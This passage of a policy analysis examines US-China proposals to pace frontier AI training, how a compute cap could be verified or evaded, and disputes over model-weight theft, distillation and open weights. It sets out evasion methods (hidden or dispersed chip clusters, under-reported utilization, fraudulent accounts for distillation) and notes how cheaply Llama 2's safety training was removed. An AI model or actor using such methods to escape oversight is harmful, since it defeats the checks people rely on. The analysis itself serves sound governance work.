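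The word "automated" matters because AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. If they did all of it, progress could become too fast for the people who are supposed to check it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, gives this as one of two reasons for slowing down. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about this summer, mainly because it now helps to build itself. His other reason is the attack on Hugging Face, which makes him fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

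Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on making models do what people intend would greatly reduce the danger. He considered a pause pointless in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how stronger ones go wrong. His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would try to coordinate with China. By November he had added a proposal for American legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without people. He also calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in that essay.

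The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, does want a halt. Its researchers believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably end in human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a full draft, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would:

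- prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations
- approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴
- forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites
- restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to check.

They argue mainly that governments accept nothing like a 10% chance of extinction from any other technology. They want both countries in the deal because if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They concede that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, that it would risk leaking secrets, and that the political will for it does not exist.

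The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, falls between these positions. Its researchers would set thresholds for dangerous automated research and give companies that cross one incentives to move resources elsewhere. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues admit they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

| Proposal | What would stop | What would continue |
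|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" statement | Nothing yet | All training, while governments build tools for slowing down |
| Amodei | Progress that outruns safety work | Training, with evaluators inside the companies |
| IFP | The riskiest automated research, above a threshold | Other research and wider use of existing AI |
| MIRI | Training above 10²⁴ operations; research towards superintelligence | Use of existing models; small training runs |

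A negotiator told that "the industry wants a slowdown" should ask which of these the speaker means. Most prominent supporters of a slowdown want something near the top of the table.

### Why others refuse

Trump rejected Amodei's call within days, saying "We're leading China in AI" and "whoever wins AI wins", according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. In Shenzhen, he objected to global rules and to anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, VOA reported. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

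Forecasts in this field can quickly prove wrong. In May Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal discussions with China on AI governance. Four months later the two governments announced some. But Chan's judgement is much more likely to prove right than Mehta's was, because Trump can exchange views with China without giving anything up, while a cap would make him give up the lead he boasts about.

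American sceptics also expect a limit to bind only the United States. NIPP (2026) argues that China has a record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while blocking their enforcement at home. American companies that broke a treaty would face their own courts, while Chinese companies might face no enforcement. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but warns against any drift towards enforceable limits, and cites the naval treaty of 1922 and the biological weapons convention as agreements that also began with talks. The convention is a good example of the danger, but the naval treaty is a mixed one because it restrained battleship building for more than a decade before Japan withdrew.

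Another objection is that "pace" has no agreed unit. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. He is right that governments could not enforce a promise to advance "20% more slowly". The most detailed proposals therefore count the operations used in training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, treats training compute as a stand-in for whether a developer can show that its model is safe, which is what governments would like to control. Compute is an imperfect stand-in because a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless.

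A treaty would also need a two-thirds majority in the US Senate. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI has advised the US government on AI risk, calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate must approve it (Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*). However, an arms limit doesn't have to be a treaty. Nixon concluded the 1972 interim agreement on missiles as an executive agreement, and Congress approved it by ordinary majorities. Trump could also make a political commitment without anyone's approval, though he would still need a law, or companies' consent, to stop a private training run.

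Such a law has some public support. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of American adults said AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Many of those who said too fast are worried about jobs or electricity bills, so the result is weak evidence of how they would view a deal with Beijing.

### What Chinese officials and scholars say

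Beijing's public response to Amodei was hostile. He had called for a slowdown while backing tighter limits on China's access to chips, chipmaking machines and American models (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). The state-run Global Times described the plan as an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

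China's suspicion of a slowdown is partly propaganda, but it has a basis. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that China has one-seventh of America's computing power, and a slowdown combined with export controls would preserve that gap. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China. In a July speech, Xi said that AI must stay under human control and also opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

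Chinese statements about the danger are closer to those of the American advocates than this quarrel suggests. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, told state media that models should not be allowed to improve themselves continuously without human involvement, which is very close to Amodei's speed limit. After the OpenAI accident, a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control". However, no Chinese official appears to have publicly endorsed a cap on compute, and Chinese laboratories are pursuing superintelligence as keenly as American ones.

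Chinese scholars expect little progress soon. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks that a narrow agenda on rogue models could succeed where a comprehensive agreement would not. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University doubts that the two sides will get past a statement of principles, and says that concrete steps "might also need some accident or crisis". On the American side, Harris also thinks a crisis may be needed. He imagines a disaster that kills many people, after which Trump and Xi meet and order a stop.

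Seth Center, who helped lead the American delegation in Geneva, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that Beijing may instead see American doubts as an opening. Chinese companies could keep selling their systems around the world while Americans argue about whether their own are safe.

Even an equal cap would affect the two countries differently. Suppose both limited every training run to 10²⁶ operations. American companies, which have seven times the computing power, could complete seven such runs in the time Chinese companies took to complete one. But they could no longer use their extra computing power to train larger models than anyone else, so Chinese models would gradually catch up at the cap. Washington could see the cap as giving away its lead, while Beijing could see it as a way to keep China from running enough experiments. Goldstein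 and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Given how Beijing responded to earlier pressure over chips, such a threat could just as easily end the talks.

### How long a forbidden run takes

A negotiator might start from 10²⁶ operations, the figure that California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that training uses 40% of that speed. The run then takes

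10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

which is about 2.9 million chip-days. A company with 100,000 chips would need 29 days. A secret project with 10,000 chips would need about 290.

| Size of run | 100,000 chips | 10,000 hidden chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 29 days | 290 days | About 500 years |
| 10²⁴ operations | 7 hours | 3 days | 5 years |
| 10²² operations | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 18 days |

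A low cap is safer if everyone obeys it but far easier to break in secret. A project with 10,000 hidden chips could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ in about three days, before any inspector arrived. MIRI's draft therefore also limits unmonitored collections to 16 chips, which would need five years for the same run. A cap of 10²⁶ would give inspectors most of a year to find the hidden project, but it would also permit models far more capable than most of those in use when MIRI wrote its draft.

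A larger site is also harder to hide. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, then 10,000 chips need 14 megawatts, which an industrial town could absorb without anyone noticing. A site with 100,000 chips would need 140 megawatts, which is much harder to explain.

### Checking a cap step by step

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors have to confirm that declared data centres are used as their owners claim and that nobody is running undeclared ones.

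Checking would begin with each government listing its large data centres and the chips in them. The other would compare the list with satellite images, electricity use and purchase records. This would make an honest government more credible, but a government hiding a data centre would leave it off the list and declare the rest.

Counting chips makes it harder to leave a site off the list. Only a few factories in the world can make advanced chips, so inspectors could start from the number produced and ask each government to account for all of its chips. But if a country has 2 million chips, a count that is off by just 2% could miss 40,000, four times as many as the secret project needs. China's chips would be harder to count, because it has both smuggled chips and domestic ones from factories that Americans cannot watch.

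Inspectors could check a chip's location by timing its replies to a server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer unless someone has copied the secret key that identifies the chip. Nvidia built optional software of this kind in 2025. Chinese regulators are unlikely to welcome it, since they have already complained about suspected tracking features in Nvidia's H20 chip.

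Finding out what a cluster computes is the hardest step. Inspectors could use security features inside the chips to record what runs on them, or tap the cables between chips and compare the traffic with the owner's account. They could also rerun part of the work. A developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, and a computer that both sides trust would repeat some randomly chosen stretches to see whether they lead from one copy to the next. If 5% of the stretches were false, checking 60 of them would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one.

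Reruns can test only the work that the developer declares. To rule out extra work on the same machines, inspectors would measure power use and estimate how much computing it represents. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips claims to use them at 40% of their top speed but actually reaches 45%. The difference is enough for a secret run of 10²⁶ operations in about 230 days, even if inspectors visit the building every week. The researchers list estimating a cluster's true utilization as an unsolved problem.

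People can reveal violations that sensors miss. Inspectors could interview engineers, governments could protect whistleblowers, and intelligence agencies would keep gathering information as they do now. These methods need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. They would probably be better at exposing American violations, because engineers in the United States can talk to the press.

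| Method | State of the tools |
|---|---|
| Declarations, satellite images | Available now |
| Chip counts | Sales records exist, but no shared register does |
| Location from signal delay | Software exists; success against a hostile government is unproven |
| Security features in chips | Some are commonplace; their use for verification is still a design |
| Taps between chips | Designs, with security problems to solve |
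| Power sensors and reruns | Meters exist; the analysis is unfinished |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Available now, with unknown success |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is optimistic about the long run but warns that, until much more research is done, a determined government could probably get around the technical layers of verification. Harris similarly said in an October 2026 interview that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt did not exist. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for exercises in which specialists try to defeat a verification system. The United States and China have not announced a joint exercise of this kind.

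The closest thing this year to a field trial of outside inspection is at Anthropic. Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have access like an employee's. This could show how much an outsider can learn about a training run without stopping the work. But Anthropic invited these evaluators, and inspecting a government that wants to deceive its inspectors would be much harder.

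The inspection trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe applies fully here, because the building that inspectors need to enter contains the model. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, therefore look for ways to prove compliance while both sides keep their most important secrets. They study five families of possible agreements and make pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, so that their conclusions do not depend on favorable conditions. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is hopeful that new tools could prove compliance without exposing states' or companies' secrets. If he is right, the trade-off would ease for training, as the factory sensor eased it for missiles in 1987. However, the sensor only had to recognize one banned missile, whereas a device for verifying a training cap would have to classify a computation without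 revealing anything else about it.

### How a cap wears out

A fixed cap on training compute becomes weaker every year because developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, which means it falls roughly threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fit under a cap of 10²⁴ in a little over four years.

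Negotiators could lower the cap every year, but each reduction would make a secret run shorter, as the table of running times shows. They could also restrict the research that produces the savings, as MIRI proposes, but research is harder to check than a data centre. Testing an idea for a better algorithm may take only a few chips, and a researcher can carry the idea across a border. The restrictions would also cover much ordinary computer science, so researchers would want them defined more narrowly than inspectors would.

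Secret projects can also spread their chips across several sites. Training used to require thousands of chips in one place because they had to exchange data constantly. With newer methods, groups of chips work separately for long periods and then combine their results. If the 10,000 chips were split among ten buildings and the distance wasted a fifth of their computing, the run would take about 360 days instead of 290, but each building would draw only 1.4 megawatts. Dispersal lowers the risk of discovery only if investigators are less than a tenth as likely to find each small site as a single large one. Ten buildings also need more staff, any of whom might reveal the project.

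A cap on training also leaves out improvements made afterwards. A finished model often does better if its owner lets it work longer on each question or gives it better tools, and neither counts towards the limit. The boundary between training and use is also blurred. In reinforcement learning, a model generates large numbers of attempts and learns from the successful ones, so a cluster that is training looks much of the time like one that is serving customers.

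### Would cheating pay?

The chance of catching a secret run depends on how long it lasts. Suppose that foreign intelligence has a 10% chance each month of finding the site with 10,000 chips (an invented figure). A run of 290 days lasts about nine and a half months, so the chance of finding it in time is

1 − 0.9^9.5 ≈ 63%.

In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection was enough to make cheating not worth the risk, so a cap of 10²⁶ would deter it. A year later, a better algorithm cuts the compute needed to train the same model by a factor of three. Training then takes 97 days, the same spying has only about a 28% chance of detecting it, and the cap no longer deters cheating.

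A government that wants a 90% chance of stopping a breakout would need about a 21% chance of finding the site each month now, and 52% a year later. Intelligence agencies might reach 21% against a careless project. Reaching 52% would require inspectors with broad rights to enter buildings at short notice, which neither military is likely to grant.

If both governments feared losing control of AI, a lower chance of detection would be enough to deter them from cheating. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 34% gains nothing by cheating. One that puts it at 27%, halfway between that figure and Gan's 20%, gains half as much as it would at 20%, so a 19% chance of detection deters it. One that puts the risk at only 10% gains more, and deterring it takes a 44% chance of detection. The same inspections could therefore be enough to restrain one government but not the other.

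Fear of AI will keep leaders to a limit on training only if they also fear the AI their own country builds. A leader who fears only the rival's AI has a strong reason to cheat. Amodei's position has a mild form of this problem, because he believes that careful companies can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Beijing could likewise believe that Chinese companies can build AI safely and that the United States must not build it first.

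Fear of the AI race can also make a government less willing to punish cheating. The natural response is to resume the race, but a government that thinks the race may kill everyone will hesitate, and the violator may count on that. Scher and colleagues list sanctions as a response and, if necessary, disrupting the violator's project. But sabotaging another nuclear power's prized national programme could start the war that the agreement was meant to prevent.

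### Steps short of a cap

On present evidence, a cap on training fails the tests of relative position and visible breaches, and a halt fails them more clearly. Asia Society also thinks a single arms control treaty is unlikely to emerge from the next year or two of talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Fortune that a deal between the two leaders "is like a one-page document". The promise itself may be that short, but the terms for verifying it do not exist yet.

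That annex is worth starting before anyone agrees to a limit. If Jiang and Harris are right that only a disaster would bring the leaders to a serious deal, the leaders will then have weeks to decide and will use whatever tools are ready. IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and draft guidelines on rapid gains in capability. The Center for American Progress wanted the two sides to discuss pacing explicitly in September but did not expect a treaty.

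The overlap between Xue Lan and Amodei on self-improving AI offers a sentence that both governments might accept:

> Each side will require a responsible person to approve any training run in which AI systems do most of the work of building a more capable model. Technical teams from both sides will test ways to measure how much computing a data centre does without revealing what it computes.

The approval rule has the same weakness as a requirement for human control of weapons, because one signature could cover months of automated work. In the United States, it would also need a new law or the companies' consent. Trump might accept it more readily than a cap, since it wouldn't slow down anyone who already has a person in charge.

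The technical test could take place at an old data centre in a third country, with chips that neither side minds the other seeing. Its most useful result would be a published margin of error. If the teams could measure computing only to within 10%, a government could hide as much work at a site with 100,000 chips as in the secret project with 10,000, and both governments would know not to sign a cap that depended on the measurement. With an error of 1%, the hidden training run would take about eight years instead of 290 days, and each side could for the first time check the other's promise to limit training at declared sites.

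## Access to models

A limit on training would apply to models that companies have yet to build. The two governments also disagree about who may copy or use the models that already exist. A negotiator could seek four different promises:

- not to steal the other side's model weights
- not to train models on the outputs of the other side's models without permission, which is a form of distillation
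- to hold back dangerous open-weight models
- to let the other side use or inspect models that developers keep from the public.

Neither government has made any of these promises to the other. American officials often call both stealing a model's weights and distilling the model "theft", but an agreement has to separate them, because stealing weights requires getting into a company's computers, while any customer with an account can distil a model.

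### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the owner's safeguards. The weights of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 1.6 terabytes. Sending them out of a data centre would take under four hours at one gigabit per second, but about 15 days at a hundredth of that speed. Limiting outgoing traffic therefore gives a developer more time to notice a theft. RAND, an American research institute, counted 38 ways to steal weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* and judged that no company could yet keep out the most capable state hackers.

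The best precedent for a promise against such theft is the one Obama and Xi made in September 2015. They agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The agreement left both governments free to spy for national security, and the word "knowingly" let either blame hackers it claimed not to control.

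FireEye's count of break-ins by groups based in China fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. In the three weeks after the pledge, however, CrowdStrike, another American security company, saw hackers linked to the Chinese government try to enter the networks of seven technology and drug companies. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that the theft had continued. That December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking companies around the world in association with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

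Washington's May 2014 charges against five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking match the start of the fall in hacking better than the pledge does. American officials were also preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's 2015 visit. Xi was reorganizing the armed forces and fighting corruption, which made it riskier for military hackers to work for companies on the side. Part of the fall may not have been real, because much of the work moved to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were harder to detect.

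In the compliance condition, the threat of sanctions made L, the loss from being caught, unusually high in 2015. L fell as the threat faded, p fell as the hackers improved, and stealing became worthwhile again. This explanation fits the dates better than the idea that Beijing respected the promise and later changed its mind, though nobody outside the Chinese government can confirm it.

The 2015 wording would protect weights badly. A stolen frontier model can serve a company and an army at the same time, so a government caught with one could say it wanted the model for defence. A drafter would have to leave out the purpose:

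> Neither government will conduct or knowingly support the theft of model weights from companies.

China would give up more than the United States under a mutual promise not to steal model weights, because American spies gain little by stealing weights that Chinese developers publish anyway. American intelligence agencies might still object, since they would want the weights of any unpublished model that a Chinese company built for the military. Beijing could sign easily because it already denies stealing trade secrets. Judging by the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking, the promise would last about as long as the threat used to secure it.

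### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to answer in the same way. The developer can also ask the strong model to grade the weaker one's attempts, or to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. The strong model's weights never leave their owner's computers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), distillation is legitimate and common, and companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. American companies object when a competitor distills their models in breach of their terms.

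Distillation is hard to tell from ordinary use because each request looks innocent. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks its model, Claude, to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. Any bank might send such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Individual accounts can look ordinary even in the largest campaign that Anthropic has reported. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, the company accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, 2026). That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but each account averaged only about 26 a day, fewer than a busy programmer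 might send.

*Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who compared the search for distillers to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and a detector flags 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 22,500 distillers and 99,750 honest customers, so fewer than one in five flagged accounts belongs to a distiller. Developers do better by looking for accounts that share payment methods or act in coordination, but resellers make this difficult. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests.

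### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI made the first complaint of 2026 in a memo to a House committee on 12 February, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models (Taipei Times, 2026). Anthropic followed with a complaint that included figures on 23 February. On 23 April, a White House memo made a similar accusation against entities based mainly in China but named no companies (Defense One, 2026). On 8 September, a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named six companies (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026).

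| Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 12 February | DeepSeek | No count in press reports |
| Anthropic, 23 February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, 23 February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, 23 February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| White House, 23 April | Entities based mainly in China, none named | Tens of thousands of proxy accounts |
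| Anthropic, 10 June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges, almost 25,000 accounts |
| Three US agencies, 8 September | All four, plus StepFun and Z.AI | Billions of tokens (fragments of text) over millions of exchanges |

Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts across its three February cases. It traced some requests to particular DeepSeek researchers. It also detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The evidence is detailed, but it comes from a competitor that also wants tighter chip controls, and outsiders would need Anthropic's logs to check it.

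The advisory is less careful than Anthropic's account. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but neither was available until later. They also list GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to use. These errors don't refute the main charge, but a Chinese negotiator would raise them.

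The agencies also believe the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is much less than government direction. A promise worded like the 2015 one, not to "knowingly support" the practice, might not cover a government that knew about it but did not stop it.

It is unclear how much the Chinese companies gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contain very little text compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens it used to train V3. But DeepSeek reported using only about 800,000 examples in a later stage of training R1, and 150,000 good answers could matter a lot at that stage. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, was more cautious in the April memo, writing that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times.

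The memo promised to share intelligence with American companies and explore ways to punish offenders. It imposed no sanctions, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. That week, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would require the government to assess such attacks and list those responsible, and would authorize sanctions against them (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026)). In July, Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions after Moonshot released a model said to rival some of the best American ones.

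For now, companies mostly have to defend themselves. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes the agencies' advice, which includes sending suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. With a detector like the one above, four-fifths of the customers sent to the weaker model would be innocent.

### China's reply

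China's Commerce Ministry answered the advisory a day later. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson called the charges baseless, described distillation as a neutral method that American companies also use, and accused Washington of using security agencies to protect private commercial interests. The ministry offered to hold government-to-government talks on AI but threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

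The fullest version of the Chinese case is Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). Its examples include Alpaca and Vicuna, early Stanford and Berkeley models trained on material from OpenAI's GPT models. It notes that no court has clearly settled whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property. It also credits Chinese progress to original designs, such as DeepSeek's more efficient way of handling long texts, which a developer could not simply copy from another model's answers.

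The charge of double standards has some merit. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, and music publishers are suing it over song lyrics. The American company Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model. Global Times (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Meta used Alibaba's Qwen in training one of its own models.

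But Moonshot and Alibaba had published the weights of those models for others to build on, while Anthropic does not sell access in China and the accused companies allegedly used false accounts. The fraud is therefore a better subject for a commitment than the technique:

> Each side will prohibit the use of false identities to obtain access to the other side's AI models.

Beijing has some power to enforce this, because its rules already cover companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public, and it could close the resellers that operate openly. But it has little reason to, because American companies don't need false identities to download Chinese weights, so only China would give anything up. Beijing might ask for legal access in return, which Washington would refuse. Companies also lose very little by cheating at present, since one that Anthropic catches loses its accounts and opens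 new ones. Even very good detection won't deter them while the penalty is this small.

### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that finds a fault in a model on its own servers can correct it or switch the model off. It can't do either once it has published the weights, because thousands of people may have copies. In 2023 Meta's first Llama model was circulating on file-sharing networks about a week after Meta began releasing it to approved researchers. People who have the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. Later that year, researchers removed most of the safety training from the largest Llama 2 model for less than $200.

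Open-weight models can give the public dangerous abilities even if the leading developers are careful. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind, on average. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. Based on those estimates, an open-weight equivalent of a model announced in April 2026 would be expected between July and December of that year.

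Both estimates are a year old, so the gap may have changed, and neither measures the American lead over China. According to Global Times, Stanford's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead as of March 2026 in Arena ratings, which depend on users' votes. Highload's *Китай хотів отримати доступ до Claude Mythos*, citing The New York Times, reports that some American officials believed in May that the American lead had grown from six months to nine months or even a year. Users may see little difference between two models in conversation even if one is much better at finding flaws in software.

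Chinese companies have strong commercial reasons to keep publishing model weights. Free weights attract foreign developers who would hesitate to send their data to a server in China. Fudan counts more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, compared with 27,000 from Llama. In October, Amazon's cloud service began offering GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Since most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, Beijing would see a limit on publishing weights as a way to remove its companies from the market.

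The US government doesn't want a limit either. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages American companies to publish open models so that the world doesn't come to depend on Chinese ones. The Straits Times reported that in November Bessent called some Chinese models "dangerous" and said hackers were using them in attacks, but that his remedy was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

It would be easy to see whether the two countries were keeping a promise of this kind, because anyone can look at a download page. Negotiators could therefore try for a delay, which costs less than a ban:

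> Each side will ask developers to offer a frontier model only through their own servers for 60 days before publishing its weights.

During the 60 days, the developer could correct serious faults, and others could repair the software flaws that the model finds. Some companies already withhold models for commercial reasons, as Alibaba did with the weights of Qwen3-Max in 2025. But 60 days is a long time for a company whose free model is attractive because it is new, and either government would need a new rule to compel its developers to wait.

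### DeepSeek on government computers

A government can refuse to use a foreign model even if it can't recall it. On 19 October the US Department of Homeland Security published an order that bars civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek products and requires them to remove any already on their systems. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) dates the order to 24 July, whereas CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the secretary's letter to 26 June. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), agencies can request exceptions, and the order doesn't cover their national security systems, which come under separate authorities.

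The department's main reason for the order is that DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the state has broad powers to demand it. This is a good argument against DeepSeek's own app. The order also appears to cover contractors' tools that run DeepSeek's published weights on American servers, and the argument is much weaker there. For those tools, the department's only remaining argument is that the models may contain malware or other weaknesses.

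Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that China opposes the "over-generalization of national security", according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. Beijing is unlikely to get the order lifted through the AI dialogue, since each government can decide alone what its own offices use. The order does not stop American companies or individuals from downloading DeepSeek's models.

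### Models that developers keep back

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to release it publicly because it is so good at finding software flaws. The US government and more than 40 partner organizations got access for defensive work, according to Highload. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to a successor, Mythos 5, over national security risks. Two weeks later it let more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions use the model again (ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access* (2026)). The controls were partly a response to fears that a group with links to China had already gained access, according to a Semafor report cited in TechNews' *Anthropic 遭出口管制有原因，外媒：中國存取模型釀疑慮* (2026).

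China has asked for access, though apparently only informally. At a Carnegie Endowment meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic to let Beijing use Mythos, and Anthropic refused. Governments often test ideas through such unofficial contacts. The request alarmed White House security staff. By August, officials in Beijing were privately asking why Anthropic would not let China use the model for normal purposes, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. They also feared that the United States would use it to attack China.

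Giving China access to the model would not remove its reasonable fear that the United States might use the model to attack it. The model can find security flaws equally well for attackers and defenders, so the United States would be trying to reassure China by giving it the same means of attack. Letting Chinese specialists inspect the model under supervision would reveal less, but it would also confirm how strong the model is, which could make China more anxious.

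China could have some of the protection without the model. Both countries depend on the same open-source software, and repairing it with new models was one of the few topics on which Kimmel's former negotiators were hopeful. A clause could read:

> Each side will encourage developers of restricted models to look for flaws in open-source software that both countries use, and to report them to its maintainers.

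Users in China can get a published fix as soon as users in the United States can. But attackers can use the fix to find the flaw, which temporarily increases the danger to hospitals and power companies that update slowly. Published fixes also leave out software that only Chinese companies make, because including it would require those companies to give an American developer their source code. Beijing would also suspect that American agencies learn of the flaws first, and nobody could disprove this.

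### Guarding weights against third parties

Both governments would lose if criminals or terrorists stole a model like Mythos. The two could promise to prevent that without promising anything about their own spies:

> Each side will require the developers it regulates to protect the weights of unpublished frontier models against theft by criminals and terrorists.

The two governments could set the level using the five grades of security in RAND's report. The third would stop most criminal groups and disloyal employees, while the fourth and fifth are meant to stop state hackers. If the governments required only the third, neither would have to help the other defend against its own intelligence services. Each could require stronger security at home, and Washington probably will, since in June Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign theft (The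 Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*).

This rule gives neither country an advantage, so it does better on relative position than bans on state theft, distillation or open weights. Domestic control is harder. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unpublished weights, but it sets no minimum standard, and a theft counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. Congress would have to add a standard, or the federal government could write one into its contracts. China would need a rule that specifically covers weights, and it would apply to fewer models because Chinese companies publish the weights of so many of theirs.

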